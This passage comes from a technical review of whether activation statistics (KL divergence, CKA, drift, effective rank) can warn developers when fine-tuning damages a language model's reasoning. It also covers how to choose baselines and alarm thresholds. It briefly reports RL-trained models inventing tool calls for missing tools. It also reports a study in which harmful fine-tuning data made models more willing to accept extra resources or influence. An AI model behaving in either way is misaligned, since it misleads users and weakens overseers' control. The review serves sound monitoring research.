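| L1 activation change | 0.52 |

All the output measures here used inputs from the new task, so a developer can use KL this way without data from the old task. This is convenient because a language model has too many old tasks to test.

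The L2 distance between output distributions did no better than activation change, so comparing outputs isn't enough to predict forgetting well. Unlike L2, KL also weights changes by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. L1 and L2 are simple measures of activation change, and a better-chosen statistic might have scored higher.

Shenfeld and colleagues also varied KL deliberately. For each digit picture, they calculated which distribution over the correct labels was closest in KL to the pretrained network's answers. Networks trained with SFT on labels drawn from those distributions forgot less than networks trained with RL. Networks trained with SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network forgot about as much as those trained with RL. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the model that training produces, not on whether the training method is SFT or RL.

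Activations drifted under every method, but forgetting rose with drift along a different curve for each one, which makes drift a poor common predictor. Suppose four SFT runs end with drifts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four RL runs do the same. The SFT runs lose 6 points of accuracy per unit of drift, and the RL runs lose 2. Drift predicts forgetting perfectly within each method. When all eight runs are pooled, the best curve predicts a loss of 4 points per unit, which is wrong for every run, and R² is 0.40.

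The pooled R² of 0.55 is evidence against a single drift threshold for all kinds of fine-tuning, but separate thresholds for SFT and RL could still work. A developer who always uses SFT doesn't need a curve that also fits RL, so a separate R² for each method would be more useful here.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared KL with activation change only on this small network. For language models, they measured how similar the activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs were before and after fine-tuning, using a variant of CKA that uses only each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models that did about equally well on the new task. The SFT models had also forgotten more, as expected if activation change tracks forgetting. However, this is a comparison between two training methods, and they did not test whether similarity predicts how much a given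 language model forgets.

### KL in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for forward KL in their language models, which are all versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Two later papers found less agreement, and noise may not be the whole explanation.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They used GRPO, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and SFT on correct answers from a much larger model. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, which included competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They computed forward KL on 100 examples of the new task, and judging by its size,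 it appears to be summed over whole answers.

| New task | Method | Forward KL | Accuracy lost on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | SFT, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | SFT, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Countdown | SFT, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
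| | SFT, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The correlation between KL and lost accuracy was 0.52 after adding the same nine combinations for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so a straight line explains 27% of the variation. GRPO had the smallest KL and lost the least accuracy on every task in both models, which supports the main claim of Shenfeld and colleagues. KL was much less useful for comparing the two kinds of SFT, because the kind with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.37 for the 12 runs that didn't use GRPO.

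A threshold would work badly here too. Llama lost 35 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a KL of 39.3, but lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6. Any threshold low enough to flag the damaged MMLU model would also flag the undamaged Countdown model. This is partly because KL was far larger on Countdown with every method, so a developer would need at least a separate threshold for each task.

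In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested KL as a predictor of forgetting in models that learn from documents instead of questions and answers. The documents were either invented news articles or biomedical texts. They correlated the average KL per token on the training documents with forgetting on IFEval and on hard competition mathematics.

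| Model | Training documents | Correlation, IFEval | Correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| | biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the eight correlations are negative, meaning that versions with more KL tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned versions, so it would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, which left less for KL to predict. These results are too weak to confirm or rule out that KL predicts forgetting.

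If high KL causes forgetting, penalizing KL during training should reduce forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues added such a penalty while training on the news articles, and it helped Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct more than Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The 3B model's mathematics score fell from 37% before training to 36% with the penalty and 24% without it. The 7B model's score fell from 50% to 28% with the penalty and 24% without it. Perhaps the penalty, which had the same strength in both cases, lowered KL less in the larger model.

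A single drift measurement also can't show which abilities a model has lost. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles roughly halved Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score in mathematics but only lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, from 54% to 52%. This run has one KL on the training documents and one activation drift on any given probe set, and neither number alone could show that mathematics had suffered much more than the other tasks.

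Fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the model had gained in post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Across seven tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Both the gain and the loss are differences from the same score, so any error in that score raises the correlation a little. This pattern is a good reason for developers to concentrate on mathematics, code and instruction-following when choosing probe text or test problems.

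### Ranking image models by CKA

The best result for an activation statistic comes from image classification. The model CLIP matches pictures with written descriptions, so it can sort pictures into categories without further training. Fine-tuning it on one kind of picture usually makes it worse at others. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) asked whether internal measurements could predict this loss without labelled data.

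Xia fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images or pet photographs, training either all the weights of its image encoder or only small LoRA matrices and the encoder's final projection. Repeating each combination with four learning rates and three random seeds gave 48 core runs. After each of six epochs, Xia used about 200 unlabelled pictures from the new task to compute linear CKA between the fine-tuned and starting models, averaged over 12 layers. The outcome was the share of CLIP's original accuracy that remained after fine-tuning, measured on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Xia later added 48 runs on two more datasets, textures and traffic signs, to check the conclusions.

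The table gives rank correlations with retained accuracy. Embedding drift is one minus the cosine between the output vectors before and after fine-tuning.

| Measure | Core runs | Added runs | Added runs, measured after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |

In the core runs, CKA after the first epoch predicted the final result as well as CKA at the end did (0.96 in both cases). This looks like the early warning a monitor should give, and it held up on new datasets. The 0.96 is also much higher than the 0.55 for activation change in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, although a rank correlation and an R² aren't directly comparable.

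A simpler explanation is that CKA mostly reflected the learning rate. The highest rate was 33 times the lowest, and higher rates produced both more drift and more forgetting. When Xia trained all the weights on satellite images, retained accuracy fell from 55% at the lowest rate to 4% at the highest. It also fell steadily as the learning rate rose in two of the other three combinations of dataset and method. The runs' ranking by CKA hardly changed after the first epoch, because the learning rate was near its peak during that epoch and the median run made 40% of its total weight change then. The developer chooses the learning rate before training starts, so CKA should have to predict forgetting better than the learning rate and training method alone do. Xia's comparison doesn't include that baseline.

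Within a single dataset and method, the average correlation for CKA falls to 0.79, and those runs still use four different learning rates. For Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, which differed only in their random seeds, the corresponding correlation was 0.46. The two experiments differ in many ways, including which model served as the reference for CKA, but this drop would be expected if much of the 0.96 correlation came from differences in learning rate.

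The advantage was also modest among the runs a developer would seriously consider. Xia used each measure to choose one of the satellite runs whose accuracy on the new task was within two points of the best. The run chosen using CKA had kept 50% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the run chosen using embedding drift had kept 57%. A random choice would have averaged 41%.

CKA didn't clearly beat the simpler measures in general either. Runs that differ only in their seed aren't independent, so Xia estimated the uncertainty from the 16 combinations of dataset, method and learning rate. That was too few to tell whether CKA predicted forgetting better than embedding drift or weight change, which can be measured without running the model.

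Xia had originally expected forgetting to be tracked by how widely the model spreads its attention over the parts of a picture. Within one dataset and method, this signal tracked forgetting more closely than CKA did, with an average absolute correlation of 0.86. But attention spread out in some settings and narrowed in others, so the correlation over all the core runs was only 0.36. A developer could still use the signal to follow a run after learning its direction from earlier runs of the same kind.

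### How the choice of inputs changes the answer

CLIP's task involves no written reasoning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to this report's question in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways: RL, SFT on a larger model's solutions with reasoning traces, and SFT on its solutions without them. Using inputs from three groups of tasks, they measured how far the average activation moved along its main directions, much as Xu and colleagues did for unlearning. The non-reasoning group tests conversation, common sense, following instructions and detecting false statements.

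| Model | Activation shift, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Activation shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 27.7% | – | 45.7% |
| RL | 8.5 | 53.8% | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| SFT with traces | 19.2 | 49.8% | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT without traces | 21.4 | 32.3% | 113.7 | 29.0% |

The RL model shifted least on every group of tasks, as Huan and colleagues emphasise, but on non-reasoning inputs its shift was only 3% smaller than that of the model trained on traces. On those tasks, the RL model gained 8 points and the trace-trained model lost 25. The model trained without traces shifted three times as far as the trace-trained model, yet it kept more of its accuracy. On mathematics, all three models improved, so the shifts there accompanied learning. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that nearly equal activation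 shifts can accompany a gain or a large loss.

Some of the loss may have been superficial. The trace-trained model's score for detecting false statements fell from 36% before training to 2% after, possibly because it no longer answered in the expected form.

Output KL was much lower for the RL model than for the SFT model trained without traces. On IFEval it was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT, and on MATH-500 it was 0.084 and 0.372. Huan and colleagues also measured token-rank shift, which is easier to interpret than KL. They had the fine-tuned model write an answer, then ran the starting model on the same text to see how highly it ranked each token. If the fine-tuned model's first choice was the starting model's third, the shift is 2. The average shift was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT without traces.

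This method also shows which words have changed, which an activation shift of 38 does not. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL model used 14 tokens whose rank had shifted, while the trace-trained model used 158. Longer answers contain more tokens that can shift, which exaggerates the difference between the counts. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the model had started to deliberate over a simple request.

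In Huan and colleagues' models, the shifts were largest on inputs unlike the training data. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in tool use in *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL to reason before calling software tools, then gave it requests that required a missing tool. The share of responses with an invented tool call rose from 35% to 90% when no tools were available, and the share with an inappropriate call rose from 55% to 100% when only an irrelevant tool was available. Training on GSM8K mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also made such errors more common.

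In a layer-by-layer comparison using CKA, the similarity of activations to those of the starting model stayed high on inputs from the training domain but fell on tool-related inputs, mainly in the early and middle layers. A developer who probed the model only with text like the training data would have seen little sign of the change.

The standard benchmarks would have given little warning either. The model trained to use tools scored only 1 to 3 points lower on two tests of instruction-following and 10 points higher on a test of tool calling. Activation drift on tool inputs coincided with both a failure that those tests missed and the improvement in tool calling, so the developer couldn't have told from drift alone which of the two had happened. The failure was a loss of restraint, while the model's reasoning ability had probably improved.

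These results also complicate the use of KL. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere, but if a model can stay stable on training-domain inputs while changing on others, measuring only on the new task could miss those changes. It seems safer to measure both KL and activation drift on several kinds of text and keep the results separate.

### Ranking runs and detecting damage within a run

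Most of this evidence is about ranking different runs. A developer with 20 candidate models and enough compute to test only 5 thoroughly could use KL or CKA to choose those 5. A monitor instead has to detect when ability starts to fall within a single run, where the method and learning-rate schedule are fixed.

Suppose five runs with increasing learning rates end with drifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and lose 0, 2, 8, 20 and 35 points of accuracy. Ranking the runs by drift then gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy lost. Halfway through the fifth run, its drift reaches 0.3, where the third run ended with a loss of 8 points. But at that point the fifth run may have lost nothing, or already 20 points. The ranking helps estimate loss during a fast run only if that run passes through the same states as the slower runs that ended with less drift.

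The small-network experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues offers some support for that assumption for KL, because their curve included checkpoints from the middle of training. They also compared the direction of each weight update with the direction that would most quickly raise the loss on clothing pictures. Updates that changed KL more also pointed more towards forgetting. This evidence is more relevant to monitoring than any correlation between finished runs, but it comes from a three-layer network and concerns KL, not activations.

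Rank correlations also don't determine where to set a threshold. In Xia's results, CKA was 0.68 for a model trained on pets and 0.71 for one trained on traffic signs, yet the pet model kept 22% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the traffic-sign model kept 7%. The amount of accuracy lost also depended on the test. A LoRA model trained on traffic signs, with a CKA of 0.88, kept 67% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 98% on pictures of food.

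A strong correlation within a single run can be misleading, because anything that rises throughout training will correlate with anything that falls. In the first section's invented run, the correlation between drift and the share of long problems solved is −0.90, although drift didn't change unusually when the ability was lost. Replacing drift with the checkpoint number would give the same correlation.

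A better test is whether drift grows unusually fast in the intervals between checkpoints where reasoning accuracy falls. The test should use several seeds of the same training recipe, ideally a recipe harsh enough that some runs lose ability and others don't. All the runs then have the same learning rate at the same step, so a monitor that only reflects the learning rate or the length of training can't distinguish the runs that lose ability from those that don't.

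## Whether a falling rank means lost reasoning

CKA and L2 drift measure how far a model's activations have moved, but both learning and damage can move them far. Rank statistics might distinguish the two better because they can either fall or rise. A common hypothesis is that a damaged model's activations occupy fewer directions, so a falling rank would indicate damage. If this held for fine-tuned language models, a developer could treat a large enough drop below the normal rank as a warning.

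### The hypothesis and its origin

The hypothesis comes from self-supervised vision, where a network learns from pictures without labels. Many of these methods give the network two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops, and reward it for producing the same vector for both. The network could do this by giving every picture the same vector, a useless result called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ, but only along a few directions. Both kinds lower the rank. Garrido and colleagues found that RankMe could indicate, without labels, how well a simple classifier would do with a network's vectors. Wang points out that researchers studying networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks also treat falling rank as a bad sign.

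The same could plausibly happen in language models. If a layer's activations vary along only three directions, the next layer receives at most three independent numbers per token, which leaves very little room for the intermediate results of a long solution.

However, next-token training penalizes collapse, because a model that gave every context the same final vector would make the same prediction everywhere and have a high loss. Damage may therefore look different in a language model. Effective rank also doesn't measure how many directions the next layer can use. Suppose nine directions have equal variance, so the effective rank is 9. If the variance along one grows 400-fold and the others stay the same, the effective rank falls to 1.15, but all nine directions still carry the same information.

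### A web agent that lost rank and ability together

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, found that rank and ability fell together in a model that operates web pages. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, small browser tasks such as choosing from a menu or filling in a field. They started from a version that had already had supervised training, trained it further with GRPO, and measured effective rank on fixed inputs at layer 35, near the end of the network.

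One experiment used ten tasks that the model solved more often when it sampled its actions than when it always picked the most probable token. GRPO had room to improve the model on these tasks, and it did so in most runs.

| Checkpoint | Tasks solved | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 20% | 6.9 |
| After a successful run | 42% | 7.1 |
| After a harmful run | 12% | 3.2 |

Rank halved where ability fell and held steady where it rose. These are three single checkpoints, each tested on 50 attempts.

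Another experiment used 11 tasks that the model could already do fairly well. GRPO never clearly helped, and the learning rate determined how much harm it did. The last column shows how often the model's most probable next token matched the supervised model's.

| Model | Tasks solved | Effective rank | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised training | 50.9% | 7.0 | – |
| After supervised training | 49.1% | 9.2 | 100% |
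| GRPO, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7% | 10.1 | 100% |
| GRPO, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.3% | 1.2 | 7–50% |
| GRPO, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 13.9 | 0% |

The first three models had ranks between 7.0 and 10.1 but solved about the same share of tasks. The rise from 6.9 to 7.1 in the previous experiment is therefore much too small to show that rank increases with ability. These results support only the other half of the hypothesis, that rank falls when ability does.

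The last row contradicts that half too. The model trained at the highest learning rate solved nothing, yet it had the highest rank. An alarm for falling rank would have missed this failure, although it would have flagged the model that lost a third of its successes.

To find the damaged weights, Gan and colleagues restored one group at a time to its values from before GRPO and retested the model on the harder tasks. In the model whose rank had collapsed, restoring the attention weights raised success from 11% to 37%, and restoring the feed-forward weights raised it to 40%. Restoring random weights instead gave 19% on average. In the model that had kept its rank, no single group raised success above 3%. The two models failed in different ways, but this doesn't show that losing rank caused the first model's failure, because restoring weights changes much more than rank.

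It is also unclear how much of this was lost reasoning. The model's output wasn't a valid action in 63% of episodes at the middle learning rate and 98% at the highest. A model that can no longer write a valid action will fail even the easiest task, whether or not it can still reason.

The link between rank and behavior did not hold in the 8-billion-parameter version. Learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ cut its rank from 13.6 to about 1.8 and 1.9, but its top prediction still matched the supervised model's in 78% and 95% of cases. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rank stayed at 14.4 and the match was only 73%. Gan and colleagues conclude that the larger model's rank can collapse without changing its predictions. That is a little too strong given the 78% match, and one run at 1 × 10⁻⁵ solved 36% of the tasks, a statistically clear drop from 47% before GRPO. Still, a fall in rank to below 2 is evidently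 a poor guide to how much this model's predictions have changed.

One direction growing very large, as in the nine-direction example, would explain how a model can keep working at such a low rank. The study's rank formula doesn't normalise each token's activations, so a few massive activations could lower the rank in this way, as they do in the undamaged Qwen3-0.6B.

### Rank that rises as a model gets worse

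Wang found that damage can raise rank. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps in four ways, with three random seeds each. The healthy runs used general instruction data at an ordinary learning rate. The other three ways used only one type of question from that data, 15 times the learning rate, or the same eight examples repeatedly. The table gives averages at the end of training, measured at the last layer with per-token normalisation.

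| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 174.8 | 812.6 |
| One question type | 2.59 | 179.4 | 816.4 |
| Excessive learning rate | 3.15 | 183.2 | 3.6 standard deviations below healthy |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 329.2 | 877.9 |

With all three seeds, the runs on eight examples ended with a held-out loss 75% above that of the healthy runs and an effective rank nearly twice as high. Judged by the falling-rank hypothesis, these models would look the healthiest, although they were the most damaged.

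The excessive learning rate lowered centred RankMe and k₉₅, as the hypothesis predicts. Effective rank was slightly higher than in the healthy runs, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model gives a different pattern. Wang measured an effective rank of 192.2 for the unmodified model, using the same layer and normalisation. Effective rank fell from that value by 9% in the healthy runs and by only 5% in the runs with the excessive learning rate. An alarm for falling effective rank would therefore have been more likely to flag the healthy runs.

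The runs on repeated examples gained rank because their variance spread more evenly into weaker directions. The variance along the largest direction fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total rose from 649.6 to 820.3, so the largest direction's share dropped from 13.1% to 9.1%. The variance along all the other directions combined grew by 32%. No new directions appeared, since all 1,024 already had some variance.

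Wang observes this spreading but doesn't explain it. Perhaps a model that has memorised eight examples responds erratically to other text, which would add variation but no useful information. A rank statistic can't show whether variation carries useful information. Random noise with equal variance in all 1,024 directions would have an effective rank of 1,024, the highest possible value.

In these results, a one-sided threshold on centred RankMe can't catch both kinds of damage without also flagging healthy runs, because the value is lower than in healthy runs when the learning rate is excessive and higher when examples are repeated.

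An alarm for changes in either direction could catch both, but it would have to distinguish damage from harmless change by size alone. In the runs on one question type, held-out loss was 2% above the healthy level, which Wang considers too little to call damage. Yet their centred RankMe was 4.2 standard deviations above the healthy level, farther from it than the 3.6 for the excessive learning rate. An alarm set at the same number of standard deviations in both directions therefore can't catch the excessive learning rate without also flagging these runs.

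Wang's second experiment shows how the same changes affected performance on mathematics. Each seed had 300 steps of healthy training, then 600 steps of one of four kinds of training. The table shows the range across the three seeds, with changes in RankMe measured from step 300.

| Training after step 300 | Change in centred RankMe | Change in uncentred RankMe | Loss, general text | Loss, GSM8K |
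|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.9 to −0.2 | +1.2 to +2.9 | 2.53–2.55 | 1.38–1.39 |
| Excessive learning rate | −16.4 to −4.7 | −1.5 to +14.4 | 3.14–3.33 | 2.22–2.30 |
| Eight repeated examples | +64.6 to +74.0 | +95.8 to +109.4 | 3.95–4.60 | 2.42–3.00 |
| GSM8K, 8 times the learning rate | +3.3 to +3.8 | +13.7 to +18.0 | 2.97–2.99 | 1.09–1.11 |

The excessive learning rate and the repeated examples both made the model much worse at predicting GSM8K solutions, but centred RankMe rose in one case and fell in the other. The loss on these written solutions is the closest these experiments come to testing reasoning, since Wang didn't have the models solve any problems.

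In the GSM8K runs described in the first section, centred RankMe ended slightly higher than it started, but in two of the three seeds it first dropped far enough to trigger an alarm for falling rank. The same run can therefore look like either kind of damage, depending on when the developer measures it.

Mean pairwise similarity was the only statistic that moved consistently in Wang's first experiment, where it was lower in all three other groups than in the healthy runs. (Collapse in vision models raises it instead.) But the group trained on one question type differed from the healthy runs by 7.5 standard deviations despite being barely damaged, compared with 7.8 for the group with the excessive learning rate. A consistent direction doesn't help detect damage if harmless changes in the training data move the statistic the same way.

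### Opposite trends in SFT and RL

Ordinary training can also raise or lower rank, depending on the method. Li and colleagues measured effective rank across the three stages that turned Llama-3.1-8B into the assistant Tülu 3.1. It rose steadily during SFT and kept rising during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It then fell steadily during RL with automatically checkable rewards.

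An alarm for falling rank would have flagged the RL stage, which raised pass@16 on competition problems but lowered pass@256. It would have missed SFT, which caused more forgetting than RL in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. Rising rank isn't necessarily a bad sign, because SFT and DPO, which raise it, also teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

Li and colleagues suggest that SFT spreads the activations out because the model is memorising individual examples, while RL concentrates them on solutions that earn rewards. They tested the first idea on OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The later checkpoints had higher rank and, after SFT on one set of conversations, were better at predicting new conversations from that set, but not from another set. This fits the memorisation idea, but longer pretraining changes much more than rank.

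Even healthy SFT doesn't move effective rank in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues found that it rose throughout SFT in Tülu, but in Wang's healthy SFT runs it ended 9% below the starting model's. The studies differ in model size, training data and measurement. For example, Li and colleagues used only the last token of each text, while Wang used every token. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, so a developer can't assume that a published trend will apply to a new run.

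### Deleting a direction and shrinking it

The hypothesis is right that a model needs many directions. Li and colleagues took six pretrained models and kept only the ten directions with the most variance in their activations. Accuracy on SciQ, a four-option multiple-choice science test, fell from 84–97% to 16–23%, no better than guessing. When they instead removed only those ten directions, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

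The models therefore depended on their many weak directions and could work without the strongest ones, which affect effective rank most. Because each weak direction has little effect on effective rank, the measure may barely change when a model loses one it needs, as with CKA in the invented layer with the carry.

Fine-tuning can also shrink a direction without deleting it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between shrinking and deletion in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. A hidden Markov model generated the sequences by moving at random between hidden states and producing a symbol that depended on the current state. To predict the next symbol well, a network has to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

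Each hidden state had two parts. After pretraining, the researchers trained the networks to make decisions for which only one part mattered, so they knew exactly which information the new task ignored. They then asked three questions about that information:

- Can a linear probe still read it from the activations?
- Do the network's decisions still change when it changes?
- What share of the activation variance does it take up?

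If a probe can't recover the information, training has erased it. If a probe can recover it but the model's decisions no longer depend on it, training has rerouted it. If the decisions still depend on it and only its variance has shrunk, training has rescaled it.

The table gives results for the main set of sequences. Every value is relative to the network before the new training, so 1 means no change. The probe columns separate information that helps predict the next symbol from information that matters only for later symbols.

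| New training | Probe, next symbol | Probe, later symbols | Effect on decisions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| RL or DPO, held close to the starting model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| RL without that constraint | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Long SFT with strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

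In the first three rows, the ignored information lost more than 80% of its share of the variance, but a probe could still recover most of it. Across all the experiments, this share fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and the probe kept at least 90% of its accuracy in 153 of them. The information was erased only in the last row, which took 50,000 steps with unusually strong weight decay.

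SFT mostly rerouted the information, so the network still contained it but no longer acted on it, much like the suppressed abilities described in earlier sections. When RL or DPO kept the network close to its starting point, the variance share also fell sharply, but the network's decisions still depended on the information. A small variance share therefore doesn't show whether the network still uses the information.

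The paper also proves that this can happen in general. In the invented layer, a rotation was harmless if the next layer undid it. The same holds for any matrix that has an inverse, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Unlike a rotation, such a matrix changes the effective rank, and a suitable one can give the activations any pattern of variances, as long as the number of directions with non-zero variance stays the same. Lower rank alone therefore can't prove that information is missing. The proof doesn't mean that rank is arbitrary in a real model, because a standard transformer's normalisation layers leave rotations as the only exactly harmless changes.

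Li, Zheng and colleagues found a similar separation in three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the models symbols from unfamiliar hidden Markov models and used probes to read the belief state. Effective rank, measured by RankMe, was 12–19% lower in the later half of the post-trained models than in the base models. The best probe's R² changed by at most 0.05 for the belief state and, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model, by at most 0.06 for the part of it that matters only for later symbols. That part also accounted for 9–40% more of the variance after post-training, so the variance was evidently lost in other directions.

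Reading a belief state with a probe doesn't show that the model can solve a long problem, and these sequences are much simpler than mathematics. The post-trained models are probably better at mathematics than their base models, but the paper doesn't test this. If they are, this would be another case of rank falling as reasoning improves.

Shrinking a direction can still make its information harder to use when someone retrains the model. In the small transformers, a new linear output trained on the frozen original network learned to use the ignored information in 154 to 244 steps. After SFT, 2,000 steps weren't enough, although a probe fitted directly to the activations could still recover most of the information. A recovery test with brief retraining could therefore make shrunken information look erased, especially if it trains only a small part of the model.

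### Rank of the output matrix

Some studies measure the rank of the output matrix, which holds the output embeddings. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether this rank predicts forgetting. They pretrained 108 small models, with 4 million to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied settings such as batch size and weight decay. They then fine-tuned models on Python code and measured their loss on text similar to the pretraining data.

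After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on the old text regardless of their output matrix's rank beforehand, though those with a higher rank had worsened slightly more during fine-tuning. Contrary to what the falling-rank hypothesis would suggest, the models pretrained with low weight decay, which had the most collapsed output matrices, tended to do best on the old text after fine-tuning.

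However, this statistic is computed from the weights. The output matrix has the same rank whatever text the model reads, while the rank of the activations depends on the text. If the activations vary along only three directions, the token scores can vary along at most three, even if the output matrix has full rank. The test also used the rank before fine-tuning, so it examined which models were prone to forgetting. To use rank for monitoring, we would need to know whether a change in rank during fine-tuning shows that forgetting has begun.

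A comparison of two 14-million-parameter models during pretraining addresses that question more directly. Pythia-14M got worse near the end of pretraining, as the rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with nearly the same design, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, the rank fell gradually to a much lower level, but the loss didn't get worse. They suggest that a sudden drop in rank may be more informative than a low rank, though only one model showed a sudden drop.

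In the same study, the rank of the final-layer activations varied much less between models than the rank of the output matrix, and it didn't reliably predict how well the models performed.

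## Choosing baselines and alarm thresholds

Rank can rise or fall in both damaged and healthy models, so the direction of a change doesn't justify an alarm by itself. The developer also has to know how far each statistic moves when nothing is wrong, which is hard to determine. Wang set alarm thresholds using two undamaged runs and tested them on a third, which triggered a false alarm every time.

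### What each baseline controls for

Several things besides damage can change a statistic, and the developer can measure each one with a different comparison.

| Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, measured twice | Noise |
| One checkpoint, different samples of probe text | Sampling error |
| Undamaged runs with several seeds | Normal drift |
| Successful training on another task | Harmless adaptation |
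| Deliberately damaged runs | Sensitivity |

Two measurements of one checkpoint on fixed probe text should differ by little more than rounding error, but the noise is larger when the model writes its own text. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked 40 combinations of model and settings the same questions twice, to see whether they would turn down extra resources or influence. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between rounds, even though the model had not changed.

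The developer should estimate sampling error by resampling whole passages instead of single tokens, because tokens from one passage resemble one another. Wang's 31,000 tokens come from only 256 passages. Kaplan reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. If a drift statistic has a standard error of 0.01, the developer could easily miss a change smaller than about 0.03. Halving that limit requires four times as many passages.

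Fine-tuning runs with different random seeds can end up with noticeably different abilities. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across five seeds (a variance of 12.8). One healthy run is therefore not enough of a baseline to judge whether a second run is unusual.

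Reference runs should also include successful training on other tasks, because otherwise the monitor may flag any unfamiliar data as damage. In Wang's runs on one type of question, for example, rank moved well outside the healthy range while held-out loss barely rose.

Deliberately damaging a model shows whether the monitor can detect damage at all. Testing several doses is most informative because it can also show how small a dose is detectable, which a test at the full dose alone cannot. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With the model's reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers to the questions about resources and influence fell by 5 percentage points when 25% of the training answers were harmful, 15 points at 50%, 30 points at 75% and 43 points at 100%.

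Wang tried several learning rates before choosing one for the damaged runs. At 8 times the normal rate, the model recovered after the warm-up period. At 25 times, it collapsed within 25 steps, too fast for any monitor to give a useful warning. Wang chose 15 times the normal rate, based only on the loss. Choosing the rate at which the activation statistics responded best would have made the monitor look more sensitive than it is.

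### Why the starting model alone isn't enough

Successful training also moves activations away from those of the starting model, so that model is not a reliable baseline for judging whether a run is healthy. Wang's healthy runs moved further from it in centred RankMe than some harmful runs did, as with effective rank in the last section.

| Model | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 818.3 |
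| After 300 healthy steps | 812.9–814.2 |
| After 900 healthy steps | 812.5–813.3 |
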